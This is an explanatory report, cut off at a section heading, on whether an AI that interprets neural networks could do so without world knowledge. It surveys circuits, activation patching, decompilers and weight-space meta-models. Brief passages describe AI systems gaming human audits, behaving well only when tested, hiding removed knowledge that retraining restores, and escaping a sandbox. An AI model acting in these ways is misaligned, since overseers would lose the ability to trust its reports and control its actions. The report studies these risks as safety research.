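# Can an AI be expert at reading neural networks and know little else?

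## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the study of which computations a trained neural network carries out and what its internal parts represent. The field exists because nobody writes such a network by hand. Developers choose a design and a body of data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Engineers can follow the arithmetic of each neuron exactly, but they cannot explain why that arithmetic yields the behaviour they see (Anthropic, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, 2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the mechanism itself. Elhage and colleagues compared it to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code (2021, quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026).

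People began reading neural networks by hand, but there is now more of this work than they can do, and AI systems do much of it. In this report, an interpreter is an AI that studies another network, and the subject model is the network it studies. The usual interpreter is a general-purpose language model trained on a large part of the internet. It can name the author of the fourth Gospel, explain how a buffer overflow works and describe how companies train language models. The question here is whether it needs any of this knowledge to read networks well.

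### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A network's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. When the network processes an input, such as a sentence or picture, it combines the input with the weights to produce other numbers, called activations, which differ for each input. An interpreter may work from the weights, the activations, or both.

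In a language model, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit in an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron). These layers alternate with attention layers, which move information between words. Each neuron adds *a* · *w* to the model's running internal state, where *w* is a list of numbers fixed in training and *a* is the neuron's activation on the current input. The activation therefore changes only the size and sign of what the neuron adds.

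*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 pushes the model towards the word "John" when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. (The neuron's effective activations are negative, so it adds a multiple of −*w*.) A lot of earlier work relied on automated descriptions of the inputs that make a neuron fire, and the one for this neuron does not mention John.

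This neuron can be described in two ways. In a structural account, the neuron is active on these inputs and raises the score of one particular output. Anyone with the weights and a supply of inputs could establish this, even if they had never heard of Christianity or hacking. A semantic label, such as "supplies the name John", ties the neuron to something in the world. Explaining why the neuron serves both a Gospel and a password cracker also requires knowing that the tool and the evangelist share a name. Much of the disagreement over whether an interpreter could be ignorant depends on which of these two descriptions people expect it to produce.

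A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to some recognisable property of the input. Single neurons seemed the natural candidates, but researchers kept finding neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated properties. The most famous, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was in an early image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition: a network that runs short of neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, which do not interfere because they seldom occur at the same time.

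If that is right, one has to unfold the network before reading it, and the standard instrument for this is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. *Methodological disaster zone*, a text from Stanford, gives the idea clearly. The autoencoder takes a list of activations *x* and converts it to a much longer list *h*, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

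*x* ≈ *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each direction *d* is a candidate feature, and the matching entry of *h* measures how strongly that feature is present. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, and that cats produced activations along the direction (1, 1) and cars along (1, −1). A picture of a cat might give (3, 3) and a picture of a car (2, −2). The first neuron is positive for both, so it alone would not reliably distinguish cats from cars. A sparse autoencoder that recovered the two directions would give 3 units of the first feature for the cat and 2 units of the second for the car, but it would not supply the words "cat" and "car".

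Real dictionaries of this kind can hold millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* treats labelling by people as infeasible and uses language models instead.

A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that carries out one identifiable computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a circuit of about a hundred neurons is enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. They also traced how a model gets from a city to the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons handle the intermediate step, from city to state, and the researchers could change the model's answer by altering those neurons. A person who knew no English might well work out that some signal early in the sentence selects between two forms of a later word. It is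 harder to see how someone who had never heard of Texas would recognise that the intermediate step represents Texas.

Researchers are arguing over whether they needed sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues that the evidence for superposition was misread, and that most neurons in current models make sense without being broken down further. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. inneratom-ai (2026) offers counterevidence in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each word to keep their predictions almost intact. As models grow, the share of neurons they need falls,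 but the absolute number rises. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The outcome matters more for how much labour interpretability will take than for what an interpreter has to know, since neurons and autoencoder features both come with only a number, and the interpreter has to work out what each one represents.

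### One question that is really three

"Can an AI be expert at reading networks and know little else?" runs together three questions that could have different answers.

1. Must the skill contain knowledge of the world, in the sense that nobody could do the work well without it?
2. Does training for the skill bring such knowledge along, even if the work does not strictly require it?
3. Would an interpreter that started out ignorant stay ignorant while it works?

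The answers to these questions could differ. Perhaps the skill requires no geography, but the only known way to produce a competent interpreter begins with a model trained on the whole internet. Or perhaps developers could train an interpreter only on small artificial networks, but it would then learn geography from the first large language model it examined.

A remark by Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, bears on the first and last of these possibilities. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an essay Evan Hubinger wrote after long conversations with Olah, quotes him as saying that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on." Read in the strongest sense, this would mean that an AI that knows little else could not be expert at reading a model trained on human writing. But it is unclear whether the remark should be read that strongly. Understanding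 the data of a network that adds numbers only means understanding arithmetic, but a language model's data include the Gospels, so it matters whether "understanding" means a structural account or a full set of semantic labels. The same essay reports that Olah pictures the finished product as a kind of reverse compilation, from network to code that people can follow, possibly as long as the entire Linux kernel. Such code could be correct and complete even if its variable names meant nothing to the reader, though it is unclear whether people could then follow it.

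"Know little else" needs sorting out too, because different people want an interpreter to be ignorant of different things.

World knowledge is the broadest term. It covers facts about people, places, events and technologies, but not logic, mathematics or procedure. People who want an interpreter to lack it are mostly worried about manipulation, since an interpreter that knows nothing about people would find it hard to manipulate them.

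Knowledge of security exploits is narrower and more technical, covering known software flaws and the methods for attacking them. A model could have extensive knowledge of exploits and almost none of history, literature or geography, or the reverse.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge about itself, including that it is an AI model, how its developers trained it, and whether they are testing it or putting it to real use. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave well during tests and badly otherwise. Ignorance of these facts seems the hardest kind to preserve in an interpreter, because all its work is studying models like itself.

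The neuron for "John" falls under both of the first two. Labeling it fully requires some knowledge of religious history and of hacker culture. If a developer removed only the knowledge of hacker culture, the interpreter would get half of the label right.

### A working definition of separation

The following definition is this reference's own. Fix a set of interpretability tasks, a body of excluded knowledge with multiple-choice questions to test for it, and a relearning budget, meaning a set amount of brief retraining. An interpreter is separated from the excluded knowledge if:

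- it scores close to a general model on the interpretability tasks;
- it scores near chance on the questions about the excluded knowledge;
- it still scores near chance after someone has spent the relearning budget on it.

Let *T* be the score on the interpretability tasks, *K* the score on the knowledge questions, and *c* the score that guessing would give, which is 25% with four options. The interpreter is *I*, the interpreter after retraining with budget *B* is *I*ᴮ, and the general model is *G*. Separation requires that *T*(*I*) ≥ *T*(*G*) − ε and that *K*(*I*) and *K*(*I*ᴮ) are both within δ of *c*, where ε and δ are small margins.

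The comparison with a general model excludes trivial successes such as a pocket calculator, which knows nothing about the world but is no use for reading networks. The two models should have the same tools and the same access to the subject model. The condition on chance applies to scores below chance as well as above it, because a model that scores far below chance must contain information about the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

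Retraining is necessary because a model that has lost a piece of knowledge can behave the same way as one that merely fails to produce it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide it. Hidden knowledge tends to return after a little retraining. But retraining also teaches a model that really was ignorant, so the retraining material should not contain the answers to the test questions, and a fair experiment would give the same amount of retraining to a control model that had never been trained on the subject.

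The definition leaves the experimenter to choose three numbers (ε, δ and *B*), and lenient choices make separation easy to achieve. Separation is relative to a chosen body of knowledge, so an interpreter may be separated from security exploits but not from geography. The questions test only what a model has stored. A model with no stored exploits might still find one by reasoning about a program in front of it, and a multiple-choice score near 25% would not rule this out. The definition also describes a model at one moment. To learn whether an interpreter still lacks the knowledge after reading a few subject models, one would have to give it the questions again with its notes and memory intact.

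### Why anyone would want an ignorant interpreter

People wanted capable AI that knows little about humans before there were AI interpreters. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to look for safe designs of artificial general intelligence that work without human models. They used the term "human models" for any learned model of what people think, prefer or approve of.

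Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and engineers check its work on invented city data before using it on the real city. If the AI has no model of human judgement, the engineers' approval is decent evidence that a design is good. If it has such a model, its designs may suit the engineers' judgement where that differs from what the city needs. The audit is then no longer independent, just as an exam is a weaker test of pupils who prepared by studying past exams. Even if the AI starts without a model of human judgement, engineers who keep rejecting odd-looking designs and repairing the system will, over many rounds, select for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it comes from outside the system and acts less often.

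The argument transfers readily to interpretability. An interpreter's output is an explanation, and somebody has to decide whether to believe it. Wherever a plausible story about a circuit is easier to produce than a true one, an interpreter with a good sense of what researchers find plausible is the wrong one to trust. (One that had learned its trade from human ratings of its explanations would have acquired exactly that sense, however little it knew about geography.)

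Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. If a programming error gives a system an objective nobody intended, it is better for that objective to concern abstract puzzles than human preferences, where even a flipped sign could be horrible. A model of human psychology would also help a faulty system find people's mistakes and the loopholes they overlook. They wrote that modelling humans is very close to manipulating them in the space of possible designs.

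They acknowledged two difficulties. Even abstract tasks leak information about the people who set them, so an AI could learn about puzzle-makers from a large enough collection of puzzles. Someone also has to specify a useful job without referring to people. These difficulties may be smaller for interpretability than for transit design. A network's weights are a mathematical object, and "predict what this network will output if I change this number", unlike "explain this network to me", has an answer that no human needs to approve.

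In 2020 Hubinger turned the idea into a concrete proposal, STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it never considered anything outside that sandbox. Such a system might fold proteins or prove theorems, and would be much less able to trick anyone. But Hubinger noted that a model that stays within its sandbox could still build another model that does not. A more awkward objection here is that STEM AI, on Hubinger's account, cannot help align other AI systems, because its safety depends on never thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. An ignorant interpreter is in effect a STEM AI used for alignment work. The proposal avoids the objection only if reading a network can be separated from the parts of that work that require thinking about humans, which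 is close to the question about separation.

In microscope AI, which Hubinger set out alongside it and credited to Olah, the ignorance lies instead with the people who read the model. Developers train a model to predict some body of data, verify that it is not pursuing any goal, and never let it act. People then study its internals to learn what it has learned. Olah's example is Google Translate, which ordinarily gives you translations, while a microscope would give you access to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with systems that act. The idea also raises a problem for anybody who wants to automate the reading. If people can learn about the world by interpreting a network, an AI interpreter presumably can too, and it will learn more the better its tools work.

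OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4, then the company's strongest public model, to explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2. On an internet forum in 2023, __RicG__ thought this work necessary but the direction dangerous, and would have preferred "something more narrow" than GPT (*All of __RicG__'s Comments + Replies*). *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023), by the same writer, argues that a powerful AI that solved interpretability could write down the algorithms its own network implements, replace parts of the network with ordinary code, and then improve that code without costly retraining. __RicG__ concludes that intelligent machines should not automate interpretability, though narrow tools "seem fine".

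Seth Herd, another forum member, doubted the mechanism. Herd thought networks were quite an efficient way to do most of what minds do, except arithmetic, and that a network converted into fixed code would lose much of its ability to learn. The post's fear is about a powerful system reading itself, and an AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would be worrying even if it knew little about the world. But __RicG__ also expected an AI to become powerful in most other respects before it became any good at interpretability, so skill at interpretability would be a sign of those other abilities. If the skill is separable, that inference fails, and an AI could be excellent at interpretability and have no other talent worth fearing.

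In a related discussion of the OpenAI work, one participant objected that having one model interpret another did not look safe, particularly because the interpreter would have to be the larger of the two. The reply was that the interpreter needs some minimum ability, but there is no obvious reason for that minimum to rise with the size of the subject model. If each layer performs a simple operation on the results of the layer below, a reader who has understood 31 layers will find the next one no harder than the first. The other part of the reply was that understanding another model's internals does not make a harmless model dangerous.

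The point about size, if true, is encouraging for narrow interpreters. The objector did not accept it, because a cleverer mind might use cleverer algorithms, which would be hard to understand even in small pieces. The claim about danger is a good reply to the idea that interpretability is forbidden knowledge. However, it assumes that study doesn't change what makes a model harmless, such as a lack of bad aims or of general ability. That assumption is false for a model that is harmless because it is ignorant. If what it studies is full of facts about people and software, doing its job well may remove the ignorance that made it safe.

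Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, looks for safety in an AI's aims and would leave its knowledge as broad as possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) briefly lists narrow knowledge as one way to make AI agents less dangerous, along with restricting what they can do and how far ahead they can plan. But Bengio and his colleagues propose something else, which they call Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own, and would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities.

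*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later statement of the plan by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, describes how the training should bring this about. The effects of the system's answers on the world never feed back into its training or the choice of its successors, so nothing rewards it for steering events. The paper calls the resulting predictor disinterested. It still models planning, deception and the pursuit of power in others, and predicts what its own answers will lead to.

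A Scientist AI becomes dangerous if it acquires aims during training despite the precautions, while an ignorant interpreter becomes dangerous if it acquires the knowledge it was meant to lack, whether during training or in use. A developer could try to build an interpreter that is both ignorant and disinterested, so that its lack of aims would still offer some protection once it was no longer ignorant. But such an interpreter could not do the Scientist AI's other work. Bengio and his co-authors want their system to serve as a guardrail, which estimates the harm that another AI's proposed action would do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. To do that, it has to know a great deal about the world.

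## Working out what a network computes without knowing its subject

Much of reverse engineering is arithmetic on weights and activations, which is the same whether a network handles numbers, chess or the Gospels. If that were the whole job, an interpreter would need to know mathematics and how networks are built, but not history or geography. The evidence for this view comes mostly from small networks that perform mathematical tasks. Researchers have described a few of these networks almost completely.

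### A network that adds by rotation

Addition modulo *P* works like a clock face. After *P* − 1 the count returns to 0, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to add modulo 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer the rest correctly too. Then they worked out how it did so. The network adds in four steps:

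1. It turns each input into positions on circles. For an input *a* and a frequency *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, where *k* is a whole number, it computes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It relies on five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two inputs using the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every candidate answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*).
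4. It adds up these values over the five frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

The method works because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo *P*.

Take *P* = 7, *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *k* = 1, so that *w* is about 51.4 degrees. Then cos(3*w*) ≈ −0.90, sin(3*w*) ≈ 0.43, cos(5*w*) ≈ −0.22 and sin(5*w*) ≈ −0.97. The identities give cos(8*w*) ≈ 0.62 and sin(8*w*) ≈ 0.78, which are also the cosine and sine for the number 1, because 8*w* is one full turn plus *w*. The candidates then score as follows, with a second frequency added for comparison:

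| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Adding a second raises the lead to 1.60. With 113 candidates, a single frequency would put the right answer only about 0.0015 ahead of the closest wrong answers, so it helps to have several frequencies that agree only at the right answer.

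Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the activations of the attention layer and individual neurons. They then tested their account by altering the network. The activations of 433 of its 512 MLP neurons closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons with the formula raised the network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by only 3%. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output seriously damaged the network's performance, while deleting everything except those five improved it.

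The account also helped explain grokking, in which networks like this one memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the addition circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, well before the sudden improvement, which came as the network discarded what it had memorised.

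### What the analysts had to know

The researchers needed technical skills rather than world knowledge. The main one was Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking a sequence of numbers into waves. They also needed trigonometry, linear algebra, knowledge of how a transformer is wired, and the experimenter's habit of removing a part to see what breaks.

But they had a large advantage, because they had trained the network themselves and knew that it added numbers. That knowledge helped even with spotting the waves. A Fourier transform of the network's inputs shows a few clean frequencies only if the inputs are in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on. If someone replaced the numbers with 113 unlabelled symbols in random order, the waves would disappear.

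An analyst who received the network in that state could still recover an order by running it on every pair of symbols. One symbol leaves every other unchanged, so it must be zero. The analyst can then pick any other symbol and keep adding it to itself. Because 113 is prime, this goes through all the remaining symbols before returning to zero. The analyst might have picked what we call 5 and treated it as 1, which would give a different order from the usual one, but this only relabels the frequencies. Recovering the task takes some algebra and a lot of computing, but the analyst doesn't need to know that anyone uses the symbols for counting.

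Networks that multiply modulo a prime posed a similar problem. They seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, and looked much harder to interpret than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of transform. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so you can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Researchers already knew that these networks multiplied, but they were missing the mathematics that explained how.

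An analyst who knows what task a network performs still has to examine the network to find out how it does it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changes to the training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task, modular addition.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Few networks have a formula as compact as this one. A common way to find out which parts of a larger network matter for some behaviour is activation patching. In the version that *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls denoising, it goes like this:

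1. Choose two inputs: a clean one, on which the network shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, on which it does not.
2. Run the network on the clean input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted input, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean result.

One can also patch in the other direction, from corrupted to clean, to see which swaps break the behaviour. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in a word, scores each swap by the share of performance it restores:

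share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the network scores 4 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 3 after the swap, the swap has restored 4 of the 5 points of difference, or 80%. That would suggest that the activation carries much of the information the corrupted run lacked.

Steps 2 to 4 copy a list of numbers from one run to another and compare outputs, and a program can repeat them for every layer and every word without anyone knowing what the words mean. The first step does require knowledge of the subject because, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out, the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives a typical pair, "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of". Whoever wrote it knew that the two cities are capitals of different countries,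 so swapping Rome for Paris changes the country and keeps almost everything else the same. An analyst who had never heard of either city might swap Rome for "Tuesday" instead. A patch might still locate the place where information about Rome enters the computation, but it would be hard to tell whether that information concerned the country, the city or just that the word was a place name.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises that the corrupted input should remove the relevant information and otherwise stay as similar as possible to the original. Sometimes this requires no knowledge of what the input means. For example, many language models contain circuits that continue repeated patterns. After seeing A followed by B, they predict B when A appears again. Testing for such a circuit only requires changing the earlier pair, and A and B can be any two words.

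For other behaviours, an interpreter that doesn't know the subject could try random replacements, but its results would be less reliable. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and suggests that some of them may make the model behave in ways it otherwise would not. Redundant circuits can also mislead the interpreter, because patching one may have little effect while another does the same work. People could instead write the pairs and leave the swapping to the interpreter. That would work, but people would then be supplying the world knowledge through the pairs.

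### Models trained only to read other models

A more direct test of separation is to train a model only on other networks. Such a model needs networks paired with correct descriptions, and very few of these exist. *Tracr* (2023) offers a way to produce them. It compiles a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer, into the weights of a transformer that carries out the program. Researchers can generate as many random programs as they like, compile them, and train another model, usually called a meta-model, to recover each program from the compiled weights.

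In *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Baker (2023) predicted up to 73% of program tokens correctly for networks straight from the compiler. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a decompiler on about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights, with programs of 5 to 12 lines. On 1,000 new networks, it exactly reproduced the original program 26% of the time, and 73% of its programs computed the same function as the original. The second figure is higher because different programs can compute the same function. In one example, the decompiler's program uses absolute value where the original replaced negative numbers with zero, but the results are the same because negative numbers never arise there.

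This decompiler has almost no knowledge of the world. It converts weight matrices into symbols from a tiny vocabulary of program parts, and its training programs were random, so there was no subject matter to learn from them. It would score at chance on a quiz about geography or security exploits, and it could not discuss either subject.

The meta-model's skill is also narrow. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, arranged regularly, unlike the dense weights that ordinary training produces. Baker observes that one could write a conventional program to reverse Tracr exactly, which suggests that the meta-model is partly learning patterns specific to one compiler. Baker also made versions of the compiled networks with trained weights, to get closer to natural ones. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could read, a ratio that rules out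 using this method on large language models. They add that even a correct program of this length can take a person several minutes to understand.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, studied small transformers that had learned their tasks through ordinary training. They used no meta-model. Their procedure rewrites the whole network as an equivalent program, then removes every part that barely affects the output. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count how often each character appears and pick the most common one.

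Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. For networks that had learned to handle longer inputs than they saw in training, they succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages. Extraction failed for networks that could not handle longer inputs, perhaps because there was no short program to find. *Weights to Code* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by designing the transformer so that training pushes it towards discrete choices that one can read off as a program.

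These experiments are better evidence for separation than the meta-models, because the weights came from training and the extraction procedure contains no world knowledge. But sorting numbers and matching brackets are tasks that do not refer to anything in the world, so the experiments could not have shown whether a reader would need world knowledge for tasks that do.

### The same network in a different order

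Meta-models belong to a wider field called weight-space learning, which treats the weights of trained networks as data to learn from. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe one of its central problems, which is that very different sets of weights can compute the same function. Take a network with two hidden neurons:

*y* = 2·max(0, *x*) + 3·max(0, −*x*)

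A network with two hidden neurons might have incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (2, 3). If the two neurons swap places, the weights become (−1, 1) and (3, 2). Every entry has changed, but the network gives the same output for every *x*. A layer of 512 neurons, like the one in the modular addition network, can be in any of 512! orders, a number with 1,167 digits.

A reader that treated each reordering of a network's neurons as a new network would fail to learn. Some researchers therefore build readers unaffected by the order of neurons, for example by treating the network as a graph. Others shuffle the neurons of their training networks and teach the reader to give the same answer each time.

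*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) shows how much the shuffling can help. Atkinson took an image classifier, reset about a third of its 1.2 million weights, and retrained it to pick out one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. After doing this 60,000 times, Atkinson trained a 400-million-parameter meta-model to identify each classifier's category from its new weights. At first, the meta-model's top ten guesses included the right category 47% of the time. After Atkinson added up to 400 shuffled copies of each classifier to the training data, its first guess was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

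The meta-model outputs only a category number, not a semantic label. It can correctly report that a classifier recognises category 1 (goldfish) without knowing what a goldfish is. Somebody who knew the categories had already attached the numbers to the training examples.

The headline figure also overstates the meta-model's skill. When Atkinson gave it classifiers that had learned two categories, it put both in its top ten only 8.1% of the time. Atkinson then scrambled neurons without moving their connections, which ruins what a classifier computes, and the meta-model still did much better than chance. It must have relied partly on statistical traces that training leaves in the weights, as well as on what the classifier computed.

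Size is another obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights and can take in 131,072 tokens at a time. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* calculates that even with 4,096 weights packed into each token, only 6.71% of the model would fit into its own context. There is also no large collection of fully explained language models to train on.

### Rival explanations of the same task

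Research on group operations shows what can happen when analysts of a network lack the answer key that a decompiler trained on Tracr has. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Addition modulo 113 is an example. A more complicated one, *S*₅, consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. One rearrangement followed by another always amounts to a third. Several teams trained small networks to predict the third rearrangement from the first two, then tried to explain how the networks did it.

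In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the account of modular addition to networks that combine two rearrangements. They proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that matches the product. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied the same task and concluded instead that the network works by elimination. They inspected the weights and activations and found that almost every neuron takes only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole block of rearrangements, which mathematicians call a coset. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the answer belongs to a certain set, such as all the rearrangements that send the second object to the fourth place. Otherwise the neuron favours answers outside that set.

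In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams were right about individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. On their account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, and the network needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the set. This explains a puzzling result from the earlier work, that networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The more common type needs a set of five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

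Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations unusually strictly, by turning each one into a program that must prove a minimum accuracy for the network in less time than it takes to try all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The program may use the explanation as a shortcut, but it has to allow for every way the real weights depart from it. They trained 100 networks. Trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the program based on their own account took 0.75 seconds. It proved accuracy close to 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for the others, many of which were found on inspection to deviate from the account. A program based on the coset account proved nothing about any of the 100 networks, though Wu and colleagues concede that they may have translated that account too pessimistically.

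Interventions on the network had not settled the question. Stander and colleagues had used them to support the coset account, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be true, the results still favored it.

All these researchers knew the task and had plenty of mathematics, and knowing more about the world probably wouldn't have helped them agree. They disagreed because more than one incomplete description can fit the same weights. Any interpreter would face this problem, but one that knows little about the world could at least train on such proofs, which need no human approval.

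### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, similarly thinks an explanation should let you estimate how well a network performs by reasoning from its weights, without sampling its behaviour. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest it had studied in depth had 432, and ARC had not managed to understand it fully.

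ARC tests whether a network is fully understood by counting, in bits, the facts about the weights that had to be checked to explain it, plus any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy. If the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, nothing important is left to explain. For a network with 10 parameters that compares two numbers, ARC checked signs and sizes (14 bits), compared coefficients in four regions (4 bits), and confirmed that two further pairs of coefficients were almost equal (about 22 bits). From these facts it derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. The 40-bit total plausibly matches the selection, so ARC was fairly comfortable calling this network understood.

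The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. For example, one approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other eleven have too many strong connections to separate in this way. ARC used what it learned to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that reaches 99% accuracy. Its researchers know a good way to do the task, but they still cannot explain how the trained network does it.

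The modular addition network has over 200,000 weights, so size alone does not decide how hard a network is to explain. That network was easier to explain partly because it learned a neat mathematical solution, and partly because Nanda and colleagues asked for less than ARC does. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers requires no knowledge of the world. If the network that does this is hard to read, an ignorant interpreter could in principle have the missing skill. But nobody had demonstrated that skill, and one can't yet say what a reader would have to learn to acquire it.

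### Beyond toy networks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts the work on modular arithmetic among results on toy models. Some methods that use no knowledge of the subject have gone slightly beyond toy models. One splits a network's weights into simpler components that together reproduce its behaviour. According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), the largest model that anyone had decomposed over its full training data by July 2026 was a language model with four blocks of layers. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that agents have also translated a game-playing network into code from its weights alone, although GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had written those weights deliberately.

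*Targeted Recovery* decomposes a model against a small, chosen set of inputs. Its main check on the four-block model requires no knowledge of the subject. The check reruns the procedure from different random numbers to see whether similar components come out, and mostly they do. But somebody has to choose the inputs, just as somebody has to choose the pair in activation patching, and in two of the experiments the people choosing knew the subject. One experiment used two fragments of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". The other used only CSS, the language that controls how web pages look.

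Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, because its training data vary too much. They think it may contain short programs for particular algorithmic tasks, such as the pattern-continuing circuit described above, and an interpreter that didn't know the subject could presumably recover these. Facts are harder to compress, because no formula predicts one state capital from the rest. An interpreter that knew no geography might trace all fifty connections between states and capitals correctly and still have only a list of fifty unnamed pairs.

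## Naming what a network's parts stand for

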